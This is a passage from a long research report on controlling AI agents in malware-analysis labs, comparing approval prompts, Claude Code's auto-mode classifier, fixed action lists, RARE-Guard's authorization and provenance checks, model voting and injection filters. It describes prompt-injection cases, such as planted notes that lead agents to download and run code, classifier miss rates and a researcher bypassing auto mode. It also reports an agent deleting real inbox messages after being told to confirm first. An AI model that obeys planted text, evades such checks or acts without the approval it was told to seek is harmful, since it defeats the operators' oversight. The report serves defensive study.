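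Yan also tested rules by having one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything (10.9 against 18), but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set rules, but the experiment can't show whether that was the reason.

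### A second model approves the rest

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A second language model, the classifier, judges the remaining actions, including most shell commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision to a person.

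The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. An instruction planted in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool output and adds a warning for the agent if the text looks like an injection.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Its error rates depend heavily on the test:

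| Test | Actions | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commands from Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Ambiguous tasks, tested by Ji and colleagues | 253 | 81% | 31.9% of those that reached the classifier |

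The 17% miss rate comes from so few cases that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The 81% miss rate is partly due to edits inside the project folder, which the classifier never examined and which made up more than a third of the state-changing actions in that test. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it did examine.

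In the tester study, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. But every command in the study was clearly dangerous. The study didn't test cases where the right answer depends on what the user meant, which is where a person's judgement should help most. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

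OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run 10 times. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of runs with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks switched off, so most of the resistance came from the models rather than the approval step. The Codex figures are better evidence that a second model helps, though they may be out of date because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published them.

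Willison (2026), an independent commentator, welcomed Anthropic's result but asked for outside confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four of every five attempts, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. His samples were too small to give a general rate, but his successes show that a score of zero on 72 scenarios doesn't rule out a working attack.

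### The cost of asking in a malware lab

In guidance from September 2026, Zeltser advises analysts to have the agent ask before it uploads files, installs tools or runs the sample. Suppose a session involves 150 commands and each decision takes 20 seconds. Approving every command would take the analyst 50 minutes. If only six commands needed approval under Zeltser's advice, it would take two minutes.

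The 20 seconds per decision is an assumption. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each action, which would reduce the totals to 20 minutes for the broader gate and 48 seconds for the narrow one. Reading an unfamiliar script properly could take several minutes. The narrow gate leaves time for that, since an analyst could spend five minutes on each of its six decisions and still save 20 minutes compared with spending 20 seconds on each decision under the broader gate.

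It may also improve the decisions. The testers who had seen fifty prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, and an analyst who approves all 150 commands reaches that point a third of the way through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that, past some point, sending the reviewer more actions makes the system less safe. Still, Yan's results show that people given fewer prompts don't necessarily review them more carefully.

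### What the narrower gate misses

A hijacked agent could delete logs, rewrite its notes or send data out in a DNS lookup without appearing to do any of the three things that need approval. It could also copy code from the sample into a decoding script and run part of the malware without appearing to start it.

The gate also can't catch a step the agent decides to skip. If a comment like FRUITSHELL's leads the agent not to run a script, the analyst will see no prompt and will have to catch the mistake by checking the report. Zeltser recommends confirming each important claim by another method.

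An approval gate that relies on the agent to ask gives little protection against hijacking, because the attacker can write text that tells the agent not to ask. An agent may also fail to ask without an attacker. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox. The harness therefore has to enforce the gate, which means recognising an upload or an installation among ordinary shell commands.

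Risky commands are difficult to recognize. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) added an approval layer to the agent OpenClaw, with rules that sort commands by risk and send the riskier ones to a person. Depending on the model, the layer blocked between one and eight of the 47 attack scenarios that the model alone had not blocked. With the weakest model, more than 80% of the scenarios still got through. The test involved no real human operators, so it measured how well the rules sort commands but not how well a person would judge the ones they receive.

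A malware lab can avoid some of this difficulty by placing the approval gate outside the agent machine. The host can hold any request to start the detonation machine for approval, and the network gateway can do the same for any new outgoing connection. Neither check requires interpreting shell commands. This is consistent with Anthropic's position, reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), that safety shouldn't depend solely on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards.

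A second model could judge the remaining commands, but nobody has published its error rates for malware analysis. Auto mode's default rules block running code from outside sources and weakening a machine's defences, both of which a malware analyst may legitimately request. If the classifier blocked harmless commands as rarely as it did for Anthropic's staff, it would raise fewer than one false alarm in 150 commands. At the rate Ji and colleagues found, it would raise about 48, well above the limit at which a person takes over. If the lab kept the agent's notes in the project folder, auto mode would also let the agent rewrite them unchecked.

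### Better prompts and shorter waits

Approvers need to know what a command will do, but they may not be able to tell from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that first runs the command in a sandbox and gives a second model a short report of the effects. In one case, a user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it. The trial run showed that the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The median decision took 3.2 seconds. A malware lab already has snapshots, so it could test an agent's decoding script the same way before running it on the real case files. A trial run is less useful for deciding whether to run the sample, because the trial would itself run the sample.

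Waiting for approval can also change the evidence. Three approvals of 20 seconds each would use up a 60-second observation window like the one in *MARS*. A sample with a strict time limit may quit while the analyst reads a prompt. During a debugging session, even the few seconds a second model needs to review a command may be too long. The analyst can instead approve the whole run in advance, including the debugger commands the agent may use and the maximum duration. The host can stop the run at the limit, and the analyst can repeat it from the snapshot if the agent needs something else.

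Approval in advance works less well when the sample is communicating with a live server and the next useful step depends on the server's reply. Waiting for a person to approve each message slows the exchange, and the server's operators may notice. Shan and colleagues' system treats an unanswered request as a refusal, which is safe for the lab but may waste the run if the analyst is away.

These delays are easier to justify for decisions that depend on facts outside the session. An analyst may know that a client has forbidden uploads, or that sending a sample to a public scanning site could alert the attacker. The agent and a second model may lack this information. The analyst also answers to the client if the decision is wrong. Past approvals are a poor substitute for the analyst's judgement. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners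 and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a lasting preference. So an analyst who has allowed five uploads should still get a prompt for the sixth, particularly if it contains another client's data.

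## Fixed lists of actions in place of a shell

Approving a shell command requires working out what it will do, and evidence from coding agents shows that people, fixed rules and second models all sometimes get this wrong. A lab can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the model an action list, a fixed set of operations with checked arguments, instead of letting it write shell commands. Ordinary software then carries out the operations the model chooses. In the strictest version, the list is empty, so software runs the sample and the model only reads the report.

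### Reading a finished report

*MaLAware* (Saha, Rani and Shukla, 2025) describes a tool of this kind. The Cuckoo sandbox runs the sample and writes a report, a script removes details such as timestamps and file sizes, and a language model summarises the rest in plain English. The researchers compared the output of five small open models with summaries they had written for 133 samples. The best model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.76 out of 1 for similarity of meaning and 0.39 for shared words. These scores measure resemblance, so a summary that named the wrong server could still score well. Every sample was malware, so the test doesn't show how the tool would describe a harmless program.

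Crull (2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on both malicious and harmless programs in *LLM-Based Autonomous Agents for Dynamic Malware Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology. He gave the model shortened CAPE reports on 1,082 malicious and 762 benign Windows programs and asked it to classify each program as "malware" or "benign". The model recognised 73.01% of the malware (recall), and 60.91% of the programs it called malware were malicious (precision).

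The precision is worse than it sounds, because answering "malware" every time would have scored 58.7%, the share of malware in the test set. Qwen3-4B called about two thirds of the benign programs malware, not far below its rate for real malware, so its verdicts did very little to separate the two. A lab that receives mostly harmless files would see even more false alarms. Crull calculates that precision would have fallen to about 28% with four times as many benign programs. He also tried a second prompt that allowed "inconclusive", but more correct verdicts than wrong ones turned inconclusive, and the model called even more benign programs malware.

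The report-only design should not be blamed for these results, because Crull tested it with a very small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, and had only 9.7 GB of graphics memory for both the model and the report. His script therefore cut each report from between 2 and 11 million lines to about 5,500, keeping the top levels of the process tree, the domains the program looked up, and the most severe of CAPE's signatures, which are labels for behaviours that CAPE recognises. Model size seems to matter a great deal on related tasks. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 5.95% for Qwen3-4B and 42.86% for Qwen3-8B on a test of reasoning about threat reports.

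Larger models have had trouble with sandbox reports too. On the 609 malware questions in *CyberSOCEval*, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others got between 23% and 34% completely right, where random guessing would get 0.63%. Shortening the reports hardly changed the scores. The questions were generated from the reports, so the models usually had the evidence they needed and misread it. Giving them more actions wouldn't have fixed that. But the tests predate GPT-5 and Claude 4, and newer models may read reports much better.

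A hijacked model in this design cannot run commands, so the attacker can gain only a false report. The Talos tests showed that planted text can still cause a false report, and the sample's behaviour can too. Crull found that the model treated one ordinary behaviour, which a malware author could imitate, as a sign that the sample was harmless.

The model also can't request another run. If StealC exits because its expiry date has passed, the report ends before any theft occurs, and the model can't recover the missing behaviour however well it reads the report.

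### Writing rules for the sandbox

ABLE, which Sui and colleagues built to get samples past such checks, lets the model influence the next run without giving it a shell. Its rules are written in YARA, a language for describing patterns in files. Each rule pairs short sequences of bytes in the running program with an action for CAPE's debugger, such as skipping an instruction or changing the flag that decides a branch.

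Before the model writes its first rule, CAPE runs the sample at least four times and uses the run with the most recorded behaviours as the baseline. The model then has up to three rounds to find a rule that works, and each run can last up to 200 seconds. Within a round, the model gets up to three attempts to repair a rule that ABLE's automatic checker rejects, for instance because a pattern is too short or too general. If a rule doesn't match, crashes the program or exposes nothing new, the harness sends the model the details for the next round.

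The 334 test samples were Windows malware from 2020 to 2024 that other tools had marked as evasive. Sui and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each with the same four prompts, for 16 combinations. ABLE's 79% success rate counts a sample as a success if any of the 16 combinations succeeded on it. The best single combination, Qwen3-8B with a prompt to reason step by step, succeeded on 92 samples, or 27.5%. A lab that ran only one model and prompt should expect a rate closer to 27.5% than to 79%. Running all 16 combinations took about 765 hours, or roughly ten samples a day on one machine.

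Counting any behaviour missing from the baseline as a success may also be generous. The experiment used 13,778 runs, about 41 per sample, so some "new" behaviours may have appeared only because malware behaviour varies between runs. The most common new behaviour, found in 109 samples, was a keyboard layout query, which is much less informative to an analyst than a theft. Other discoveries were more useful. For example, getting past a check in a SystemBC sample revealed the network addresses in its configuration.

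A hijacked model could write a rule that crashes the sample or skips its harmful code. The requirement that a rule expose new behaviour would reject most such rules, but one could still pass by exposing something trivial while hiding something serious. The rule acts on the sample inside the detonation machine, where the attacker's code is already running. The model also reads mostly machine instructions, which give an attacker less room to write a persuasive message than strings or console output do.

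Sui and colleagues designed the checker to catch accidental mistakes. It found 9,284 of them, mostly patterns that were too short. Without the checker's repair loop, ABLE would have succeeded on 232 samples instead of 264. They didn't test the checker against a model trying to cause harm. A lab that relies on it for security should also make it reject any debugger action outside an approved set.

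### Naming an action

With a broader list, the model can choose among several kinds of operation while software still writes the commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a list, built for a system that collects security alerts from an organisation's computers and responds to them. Like an agent that analyses malware, the model reads text that attackers can influence, because logs often record what an attacker typed or sent.

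The model may submit requests to block a network address, end a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a custom script. The central software, called the manager, supplies the template for the script. If the model could write the script itself, this action would be as unrestricted as EnIGMA+'s debug_exec.

When the model outputs a request to block an address, the manager checks that blocking is on the list and that the argument is a properly formed IP address. It then inserts the address into a ready-made firewall command for the computer's operating system and scans the command for unapproved programs and dangerous characters. A small program on the target computer runs the command only after these checks. The manager also limits how many actions it sends in each cycle and makes the model wait before repeating an action on the same target. It records every command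 with the model's reason and the result, so an analyst can reconstruct what happened. A malware lab would want to keep this record outside the agent machine, where a hijacked agent couldn't rewrite it.

Koutidis and colleagues tested the design with 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, using a local model with 14 billion parameters. The model proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Outcome |
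|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 | All correctly asked to block the attacker's address |
| Remote control through a reverse shell | 14 | 1 | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 | All asked to block an address; none asked to disable the account |

In the last two attacks, the model never proposed the intended response with the right target. The system was in manual mode, so all 41 requests waited for approval and none ran. The researchers say the argument check would have stopped the request with the wrong target, because the value wasn't a process number. The paper's most prominent result, a 94.5% detection rate, comes from a separate filter that screens text before the main model reads it, so it isn't evidence that the action list works.

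Koutidis and colleagues also count the four cases in which the model blocked an address as safely contained, because blocking is a permitted action. These blocks were harmless here because the model chose the attacker's address. The same checks would accept the address of the organisation's own mail server, since it is also well formed. To prevent that, the manager would need a list of addresses that the model may never block.

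### Checking a value and filtering a command

An argument check and a text filter can both reject a request before it runs, but a text filter searches a command written by the model for signs of danger. As with CAI's command check, its designer has to anticipate how the shell will interpret every possible command. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a case study in which the company's security team defeated a filter on code written by a model.

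An argument is easier to check than a shell command because the designer has already decided what the action does. If the action is to run the sample and the only argument is a number of seconds, the check only has to confirm that the value is a whole number between 1 and 300. Software then sets a timer to that number. Nothing interprets the value as code, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker.

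This advantage shrinks when an argument is free text, such as a file name or a search pattern. If software inserts the text into a shell command, the designer again has to consider how the shell will interpret it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that even an agent restricted to a few specific commands can run arbitrary code if the software handles their arguments carelessly. A safer design passes each argument directly to a program, without a shell. Better still, the harness can number the files in a case and let the model choose one by number, so that the model never supplies a name.

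### A list for a malware lab

No published system offers quite the list a malware lab would need, but a small one is easy to sketch. The harness would carry out these actions on the detonation machine:

| Action | Argument | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Run the sample | Number of seconds | A whole number from 1 to 300 |
| Set a breakpoint | Memory address | Must lie within the sample's own code |
| Dump a process | Process number | Must belong to a process the sample started |
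| Revert the machine | None | The harness has already saved the logs |

Suppose the sample contains a string that looks like a note from another analyst, saying that the file needs a special decoder and giving a web address from which to download and run it. With a shell, a model that followed the note could do both in one command. With this list, the harness rejects any request for a "download and run" action because no such action exists. If the model puts the web address where the number of seconds should go, the type check fails. Neither check depends on whether the address is malicious or the note is genuine.

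A hijacked agent could still misuse the permitted actions. It could run the sample for one second, set breakpoints where nothing happens, or revert the machine before dumping a process that holds the decrypted code. Each request would pass its check, but together they could produce an empty report. The lab can reduce this risk with rules that don't depend on the model, such as one full-length run for every sample and an automatic memory dump before each revert. It could also add a separate form of tool authorization that checks where the idea for a request came from.

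Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter design in which the model turns the user's request into a listed action and never sees the result. They call this design immune to injections in the data because the model doesn't read the data. A malware analysis agent can't work that way, since it has to read the results of one step to choose the next. The list above therefore limits what planted text can make the agent do, but doesn't stop the text from influencing the model.

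They also suggest a compromise with two models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the other chooses the actions but receives only values of a fixed type from the first. With StealC, the first model could read the code and return the expiry date. The second could then request a run with the clock set before that date, if the lab had added that action to the list. Restricting the output to a date keeps planted instructions from reaching the second model, though the malware could still supply a false date. Someone also has to decide in advance which types of value are worth returning, and an unusual clue may not fit any of them.

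### What the list leaves out

Suppose a sample stores its real code in encrypted blocks and derives a new key for each block from the one before. An analyst with a shell or an agent on REMnux would write a short Python script to decrypt them. None of the four actions can do this. The lab could add an action that decrypts data with a standard method and a given key, but that wouldn't help with a method the malware's author invented.

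The agent can sometimes get the same result another way. If the sample unscrambles all its code when it starts, the agent can run it, wait and dump the process. This fails if the sample quits first, or if it unscrambles one block at a time and erases each block after use. The agent could try to catch every block with a breakpoint, but it would need a way to specify what should happen at each stop. Radey and colleagues note that analysts use debuggers to define complex behaviours from captured values, traces and breakpoints, and a list with one simple breakpoint action doesn't support much of that.

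The stand-in server for Mirai, which a model wrote in Python, is another example. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* reports no known earlier work in which a model automatically built a server of this kind, so the designer of an action list probably wouldn't have thought to include it. A list could still cover part of the task. The model could fill in a form with the server's address, the opening exchange and the number for each attack, and software written by the lab could build the server from the form. That would work for Mirai and its close relatives, but malware that communicates differently would need a new form and new software.

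The main drawback of a fixed list is the work of designing its commands. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that, for an assistant that manages files, most of the work moves into this design. A malware lab would have to repeat some of it whenever attackers changed their methods. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own system, which can contain an attack but can't install a patch or restore a configuration unless its list is extended or a person helps.

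Nobody has measured how much analysis a list would lose, and none of these studies ran the same model on the same malware with both a list and a shell. ABLE's results hint that a narrow set of actions may not always be what limits the analysis. Most of its rules used only the skip action, though others were available, and Sui and colleagues think the models' difficulty with the other actions may explain many of the failures. But ABLE performs one specialised task, and a full investigation needs a wider variety of actions.

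Small gaps in the list can also add up. If each step in an analysis had a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, about 64% of 20-step analyses would need at least one missing action. In practice, the gaps would probably cluster in the most unusual samples, so fewer analyses would be affected, but those are often the ones where an analyst most wants help.

A lab can handle many of the gaps by adding a disposable virtual machine for custom scripts. The agent still uses its fixed list for everything that touches the case notes, the detonation machine or the network. When it needs a custom script, the harness sends the script and the scrambled data to the virtual machine, which has no network connection, credentials or other files, and collects a single output file of limited size. Because the agent can run any code on this machine, safety there depends on isolation, as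 it does on REMnux.

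## RARE-Guard: checking each tool request outside the model

An action list limits what a hijacked agent can request, but software that checks only a request's form will still carry out one that the malware's author suggested. Santos-Grueiro addressed this in July 2026 with RARE-Guard, a set of checks that run outside the model. One check allows an action only if the analyst has authorized it. The others determine which of the model's claims may appear in the report as confirmed. He tested the checks on RARE-Bench, a collection of harmless programs built for the purpose.

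### Correct text in the wrong role

Accurate tools don't stop a system from misjudging what a piece of text is for. Santos-Grueiro calls this error representation confusion and describes three forms:

- The system treats text from the program as an instruction.
- It treats the text as proof, for example by counting three tools' views of one phrase as three findings.
- It treats the text as trusted memory, so that a guess in the agent's notes becomes an established fact in a later session.

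### Programs in matched versions

Each program in RARE-Bench is a small piece of C code compiled for Linux, such as a configuration parser or an unpacking routine. It has a clean version with no added text, an adversarial version with text meant to cause one of the three errors, and a control version with harmless extra text to test whether extra text alone causes mistakes. Some claims also have a positive control, a version with proper evidence for the claim, so the right answer is to confirm it.

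The clean, control and adversarial versions had to pass the same behaviour checks on a fixed set of inputs. If a model describes the adversarial version differently from the clean one, the program's tested behaviour can't be the reason. The compiled files differ by thousands of bytes, so the test compares whole programs as the tools display them and doesn't isolate the effect of a single sentence.

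Santos-Grueiro first tested a bundle of defences on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, using 11,520 model calls on 30 programs. The bundle combined stricter instructions, labelled text, redaction of suspicious passages and a check on the finished answer. The models accepted the planted content in 7.9% of the scored adversarial cases without the bundle and 5.8% with it. The check on the finished answer corrected none of the 28 remaining failures, and in 25 of them it examined a part of the answer that did not contain the error. RARE-Guard instead applies its checks when the system runs a tool, confirms a claim or stores a note.

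### The rule for tool requests

With RARE-Guard, the model can't send a command. It fills in a form with the name of a tool, the arguments, a purpose and the reference numbers of the records on which it based the request. Software called Tool Authorization allows the request only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The tool is on a fixed list.
2. The analyst has granted the operation.
3. The arguments fit the tool's definition.
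4. The request stays within the resource limits.

RARE-Guard denies any request for a raw shell, an attacker-chosen program path or network destination, or an action with unlimited side effects.

The argument checks resemble those in Koutidis and colleagues' action list, but the analyst must also have granted the action. Suppose an analyst has granted only decompilation and string searches, and a planted note leads the model to request an export of the case file. Even if the export tool is on the list and the arguments are valid, the software denies the request because nobody granted an export. The software allows the same export if the analyst asks for it.

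The model itself supplies the purpose and reference numbers for each request. The software can confirm that the referenced records exist, but not that they were the real reason for the request. A hijacked model can therefore misuse any action the analyst has already granted, and it can leave out an important step.

### Unsafe requests

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on 20 new programs with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, giving 40 adversarial cases and 40 clean ones. When the prompt mixed the program's text with the rest of the material, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of the adversarial cases and none of the clean ones. Showing the program's text only as data, apart from the analyst's instructions, reduced the unsafe proposals to 15 of 40 (37.5%). Labelling therefore helped more here than it seems to have helped CAI, but the models were still easy to hijack.

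Tool Authorization denied all 15 proposals and allowed the action in all 40 cases where the matching request came from the analyst. The approvals show that the rule can distinguish a granted request from an ungranted one, since software that denied everything would also have denied the 15 proposals.

However, each analyst request was a counterpart of a planted one. Real investigations involve more varied requests, and this test doesn't show how many of them the rule would wrongly block. Allowing a request also didn't guarantee that the agent would complete the task, and only 8 of the 40 analyst-request cases met the separate standard for completion.

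### Counting evidence by its origin

The other three controls govern what the agent may claim and remember:

| Control | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Support Gate | Whether the evidence is of the right kind for the claim |
| Provenance Gate | Whether enough evidence remains after it groups records that share an origin |
| State Gate | Whether new evidence justifies upgrading a stored guess to a confirmed finding |

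The Support Gate accepts text as evidence that a phrase is in the file, but not that the program can do what the phrase describes. A claim that the program can do something may need code that the program can reach, and a claim that it did something may need an event recorded during a run. Without enough evidence, the gate keeps the claim as a hypothesis or marks it as insufficiently supported.

The Provenance Gate uses a table, which the model can't edit, that lists the place in the file or the event in a run that produced each record, called its root. It counts records with the same root as one. It can also group records with different roots if the table shows that they share an ancestor, as can happen when one tool processes another's output. It then applies the Support Gate's rule again to the smaller count.

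Santos-Grueiro gave both gates the same report drafts. One set came from the 20 programs above, and another came from 16 further programs examined with Ghidra, r2pipe (which controls the disassembler radare2), and angr (a program-analysis toolkit).

| Test | Claims | Confirmed by the Support Gate | Confirmed by the Provenance Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 programs, two models | False | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
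| 20 programs, two models | True | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Three tools combined, 16 programs | False | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Three tools combined, 16 programs | True | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

The improvement came from the grouping. When he removed the information about shared roots and repeated the decisions for the 20 programs, the Provenance Gate agreed with the Support Gate in all 384 rows. The table of origins also has to be fairly detailed, because in half of the 32 false claims from the combined tools, the records had different roots and the gate caught the error only by tracing them to a common ancestor.

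Using one tool at a time also prevented the false confirmations, but with some tools it left many true claims unconfirmed. The gates confirmed all 16 true claims with Ghidra alone, but only nine with r2pipe alone and five with angr alone. Combining tools recovers evidence that a single tool may miss, provided the system can detect when the tools are showing the same evidence.

Grouping doesn't correct ordinary mistakes. In the combined-tool test, both gates also confirmed the false claim in 6 of 32 clean cases, where nobody had planted anything. A correct decision also doesn't help if the report doesn't reflect it. The models repeated the false claim in a free-text field in all 32 shared-origin cases, so Santos-Grueiro added software that writes the final report only from claims the gates have processed.

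### Would a vote do the same job?

Radey and colleagues found that current agents lack voting, but they don't specify who would vote or on what. In the simplest form, three models each review a request, and the request runs only if a majority approves it. If planted text fools each model with probability *p* and the models err independently, it fools a majority with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At the 37.5% rate from the test above, this gives 31.6%. If the models always err together, planted text fools the majority 37.5% of the time, as often as it fools one model.

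Even with independent voters, the result is disappointing, because majority voting helps much more when each voter is rarely wrong. If three independent voters were each fooled 5% of the time, a majority would be fooled only 0.7% of the time.

Real models fall between these extremes. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Repeated answers from one model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking the same model three times gained almost nothing. For open models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

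Putting 0.6 into their model gives these results for three checkers that are each fooled 37.5% of the time:

| Rule for running a request | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three approve | 31.6% | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| All three approve | 5.3% | about 17% | 37.5% |

Adding voters wouldn't solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.6, the same model gives a limit of about 34% for a majority of any size. Requiring all three to approve helps more, but then one mistaken rejection blocks a legitimate request. Li and Hai similarly found that most of the improvement over a simple majority came from choosing the threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is. Accounting for the correlations added a smaller gain.

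Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven families, which judged how sentences relate to each other. The effective number of votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine models had about 2.2 effective votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The test did not include an attacker.

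Some evidence favours voting. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of models have made AI judges more robust to prompt injection, but it also says the models can't be fully independent because they share training data. An attacker who doesn't know which models a lab uses might fool one and not another, but text written to fool one model can also fool others. In *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School built 20 attacks against Qwen3-8B. All 20 worked on that model, and 65% also worked on the much larger OSS-120B.

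A fixed rule has a clear advantage over a vote for deciding whether a tool may run, because the software that applies the rule doesn't interpret the planted text. A vote may be more useful for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as what an unfamiliar function does. But the reviewers still need evidence from different sources, or they may all repeat one planted sentence.

### SentinelLABS's consensus system

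SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, published in March 2026, describes a system in which four agents examine a Mac program in turn, using radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and IDA Pro. Each agent accepts or rejects the earlier agents' findings and adds its own. Agents then review the disputed claims in a different order, and another agent writes the report. The system resembles voting, but because each agent sees what the previous ones concluded, SentinelLABS calls the result "a cumulative evidence chain rather than independent votes".

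The system caught several errors that would otherwise have gone into a report. Radare2 had replaced a slash with an underscore in a server address, and Ghidra's output exposed the mistake. In another sample, an agent mistook ordinary text from the Go programming language for the address of a hidden server. Reviewers also rejected a "download" command that appeared only in Binary Ninja's output.

At first, only the agent using Ghidra found the disguised strings in a sample of WizardUpdate. The other three confirmed the finding after the system asked them to check it specifically. If the lab had taken a majority vote on the first answers, it would have discarded a correct finding.

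SentinelLABS designed the system to catch tool errors and invented findings. It names four malware samples but reports no error rates and no tests with planted instructions. The system performs only static analysis.

All the agents used Claude models, so they may often make the same mistakes. Different tools give them somewhat different evidence, but a planted sentence could look the same in all four. The agents could also pass it to one another in their shared findings. Using more agents can make hijacking easier. Santos-Grueiro cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which planted text made single GPT-4o agents run code in 2–4% of cases, compared with 72–80% in a system of several agents.

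Two features of SentinelOne's design would be useful in a system like RARE-Guard. Fixed scripts collect each tool's full output, so a model can't miss a function just because it didn't request that function. The report also gives a program address for every capability. If four agents cite the same address, software could group their findings and count them as one source.

### Filters for injected text

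A lab could try to remove planted text before any model reads it. The Naval Postgraduate School researchers Crawford and McClure tested two filters on output from a reverse-engineering tool. One searched for the fixed text format their attacks used. The other was a classifier, a small neural network trained to recognise attacks from the internal output of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They drew the training and test material from 100 harmless programs and 40 adversarial ones.

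The pattern filter caught 60% of the attacks in the test set and raised no false alarms. The classifier caught all of them, but one in six of its alarms was false. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 41 texts, only five of which contained attacks. A perfect score on five attacks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with missing about half of all attacks in wider use.

On 20 further adversarial programs, the classifier caught every attack when it read a list of each program's strings, but only 15 of 24 infected functions when it read decompiled code. A lab would therefore need to filter everything that reaches the prompt and test the filter on each kind of output. When Crawford and McClure optimised their attacks against the classifier, most got past it and still misled the model.

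The harmless programs came from collections of basic C examples, so the false alarm rate on real malware is unknown. Deleting text can also hide evidence, so it is safer for a filter to issue warnings instead. If the filter missed an attack, Tool Authorization would still block any action the analyst hadn't granted.

### What live traces would need

RARE-Guard's tests were much simpler than a dynamic malware session. They used synthetic, harmless programs, only two models, and tool sessions that lasted two turns. Santos-Grueiro didn't test an open-ended agent that plans its own investigation. In the two-turn sessions, the planted text reached the models in all 32 adversarial cases, but neither model proposed the unsafe action, so Tool Authorization had nothing to deny. The State Gate also never received a request to upgrade a guess without new evidence, so its main protection remains untested.

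The design allows for records of a running program because it treats a trusted tracer's record of an event separately from the sample's text inside it. To apply this to a live trace, the harness would have to separate the tracer's own fields, such as the operation and its result, from names, messages and other contents. Some claims need both kinds of data, as when a report of password theft depends on which file the sample opened. The harness can check that file's path against a list of the files on the machine before the run, which the sample could not have influenced.

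The tracer also has to be trustworthy. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the attacker can't change the analysis tools, but a sample with administrator rights may be able to interfere with a monitor on the same machine. A lab should record network traffic and memory from outside the detonation machine where it can. Each record should show which monitor produced it, so that the gates can give less weight to records from monitors the sample could tamper with.

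Grouping is harder for a live trace than for a file because a running sample can create new events at any time. Suppose the sample prints a false statement, writes it to a file and sends it over the network, and three monitors record these as separate events, each with its own root. Grouping by root would count the statement as three pieces of evidence. Grouping by common ancestor could count the whole trace as one piece, since everything in it ultimately comes from the sample. A workable compromise would count all text produced by the sample as one source, but count the tracer's records of different operations separately.

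Tracking how data moves through the program could find more precise links, but it might miss some transformations. The Provenance Gate groups only recorded dependencies. If the harness turns the trace into a plain summary first, the gate can't recover those dependencies.

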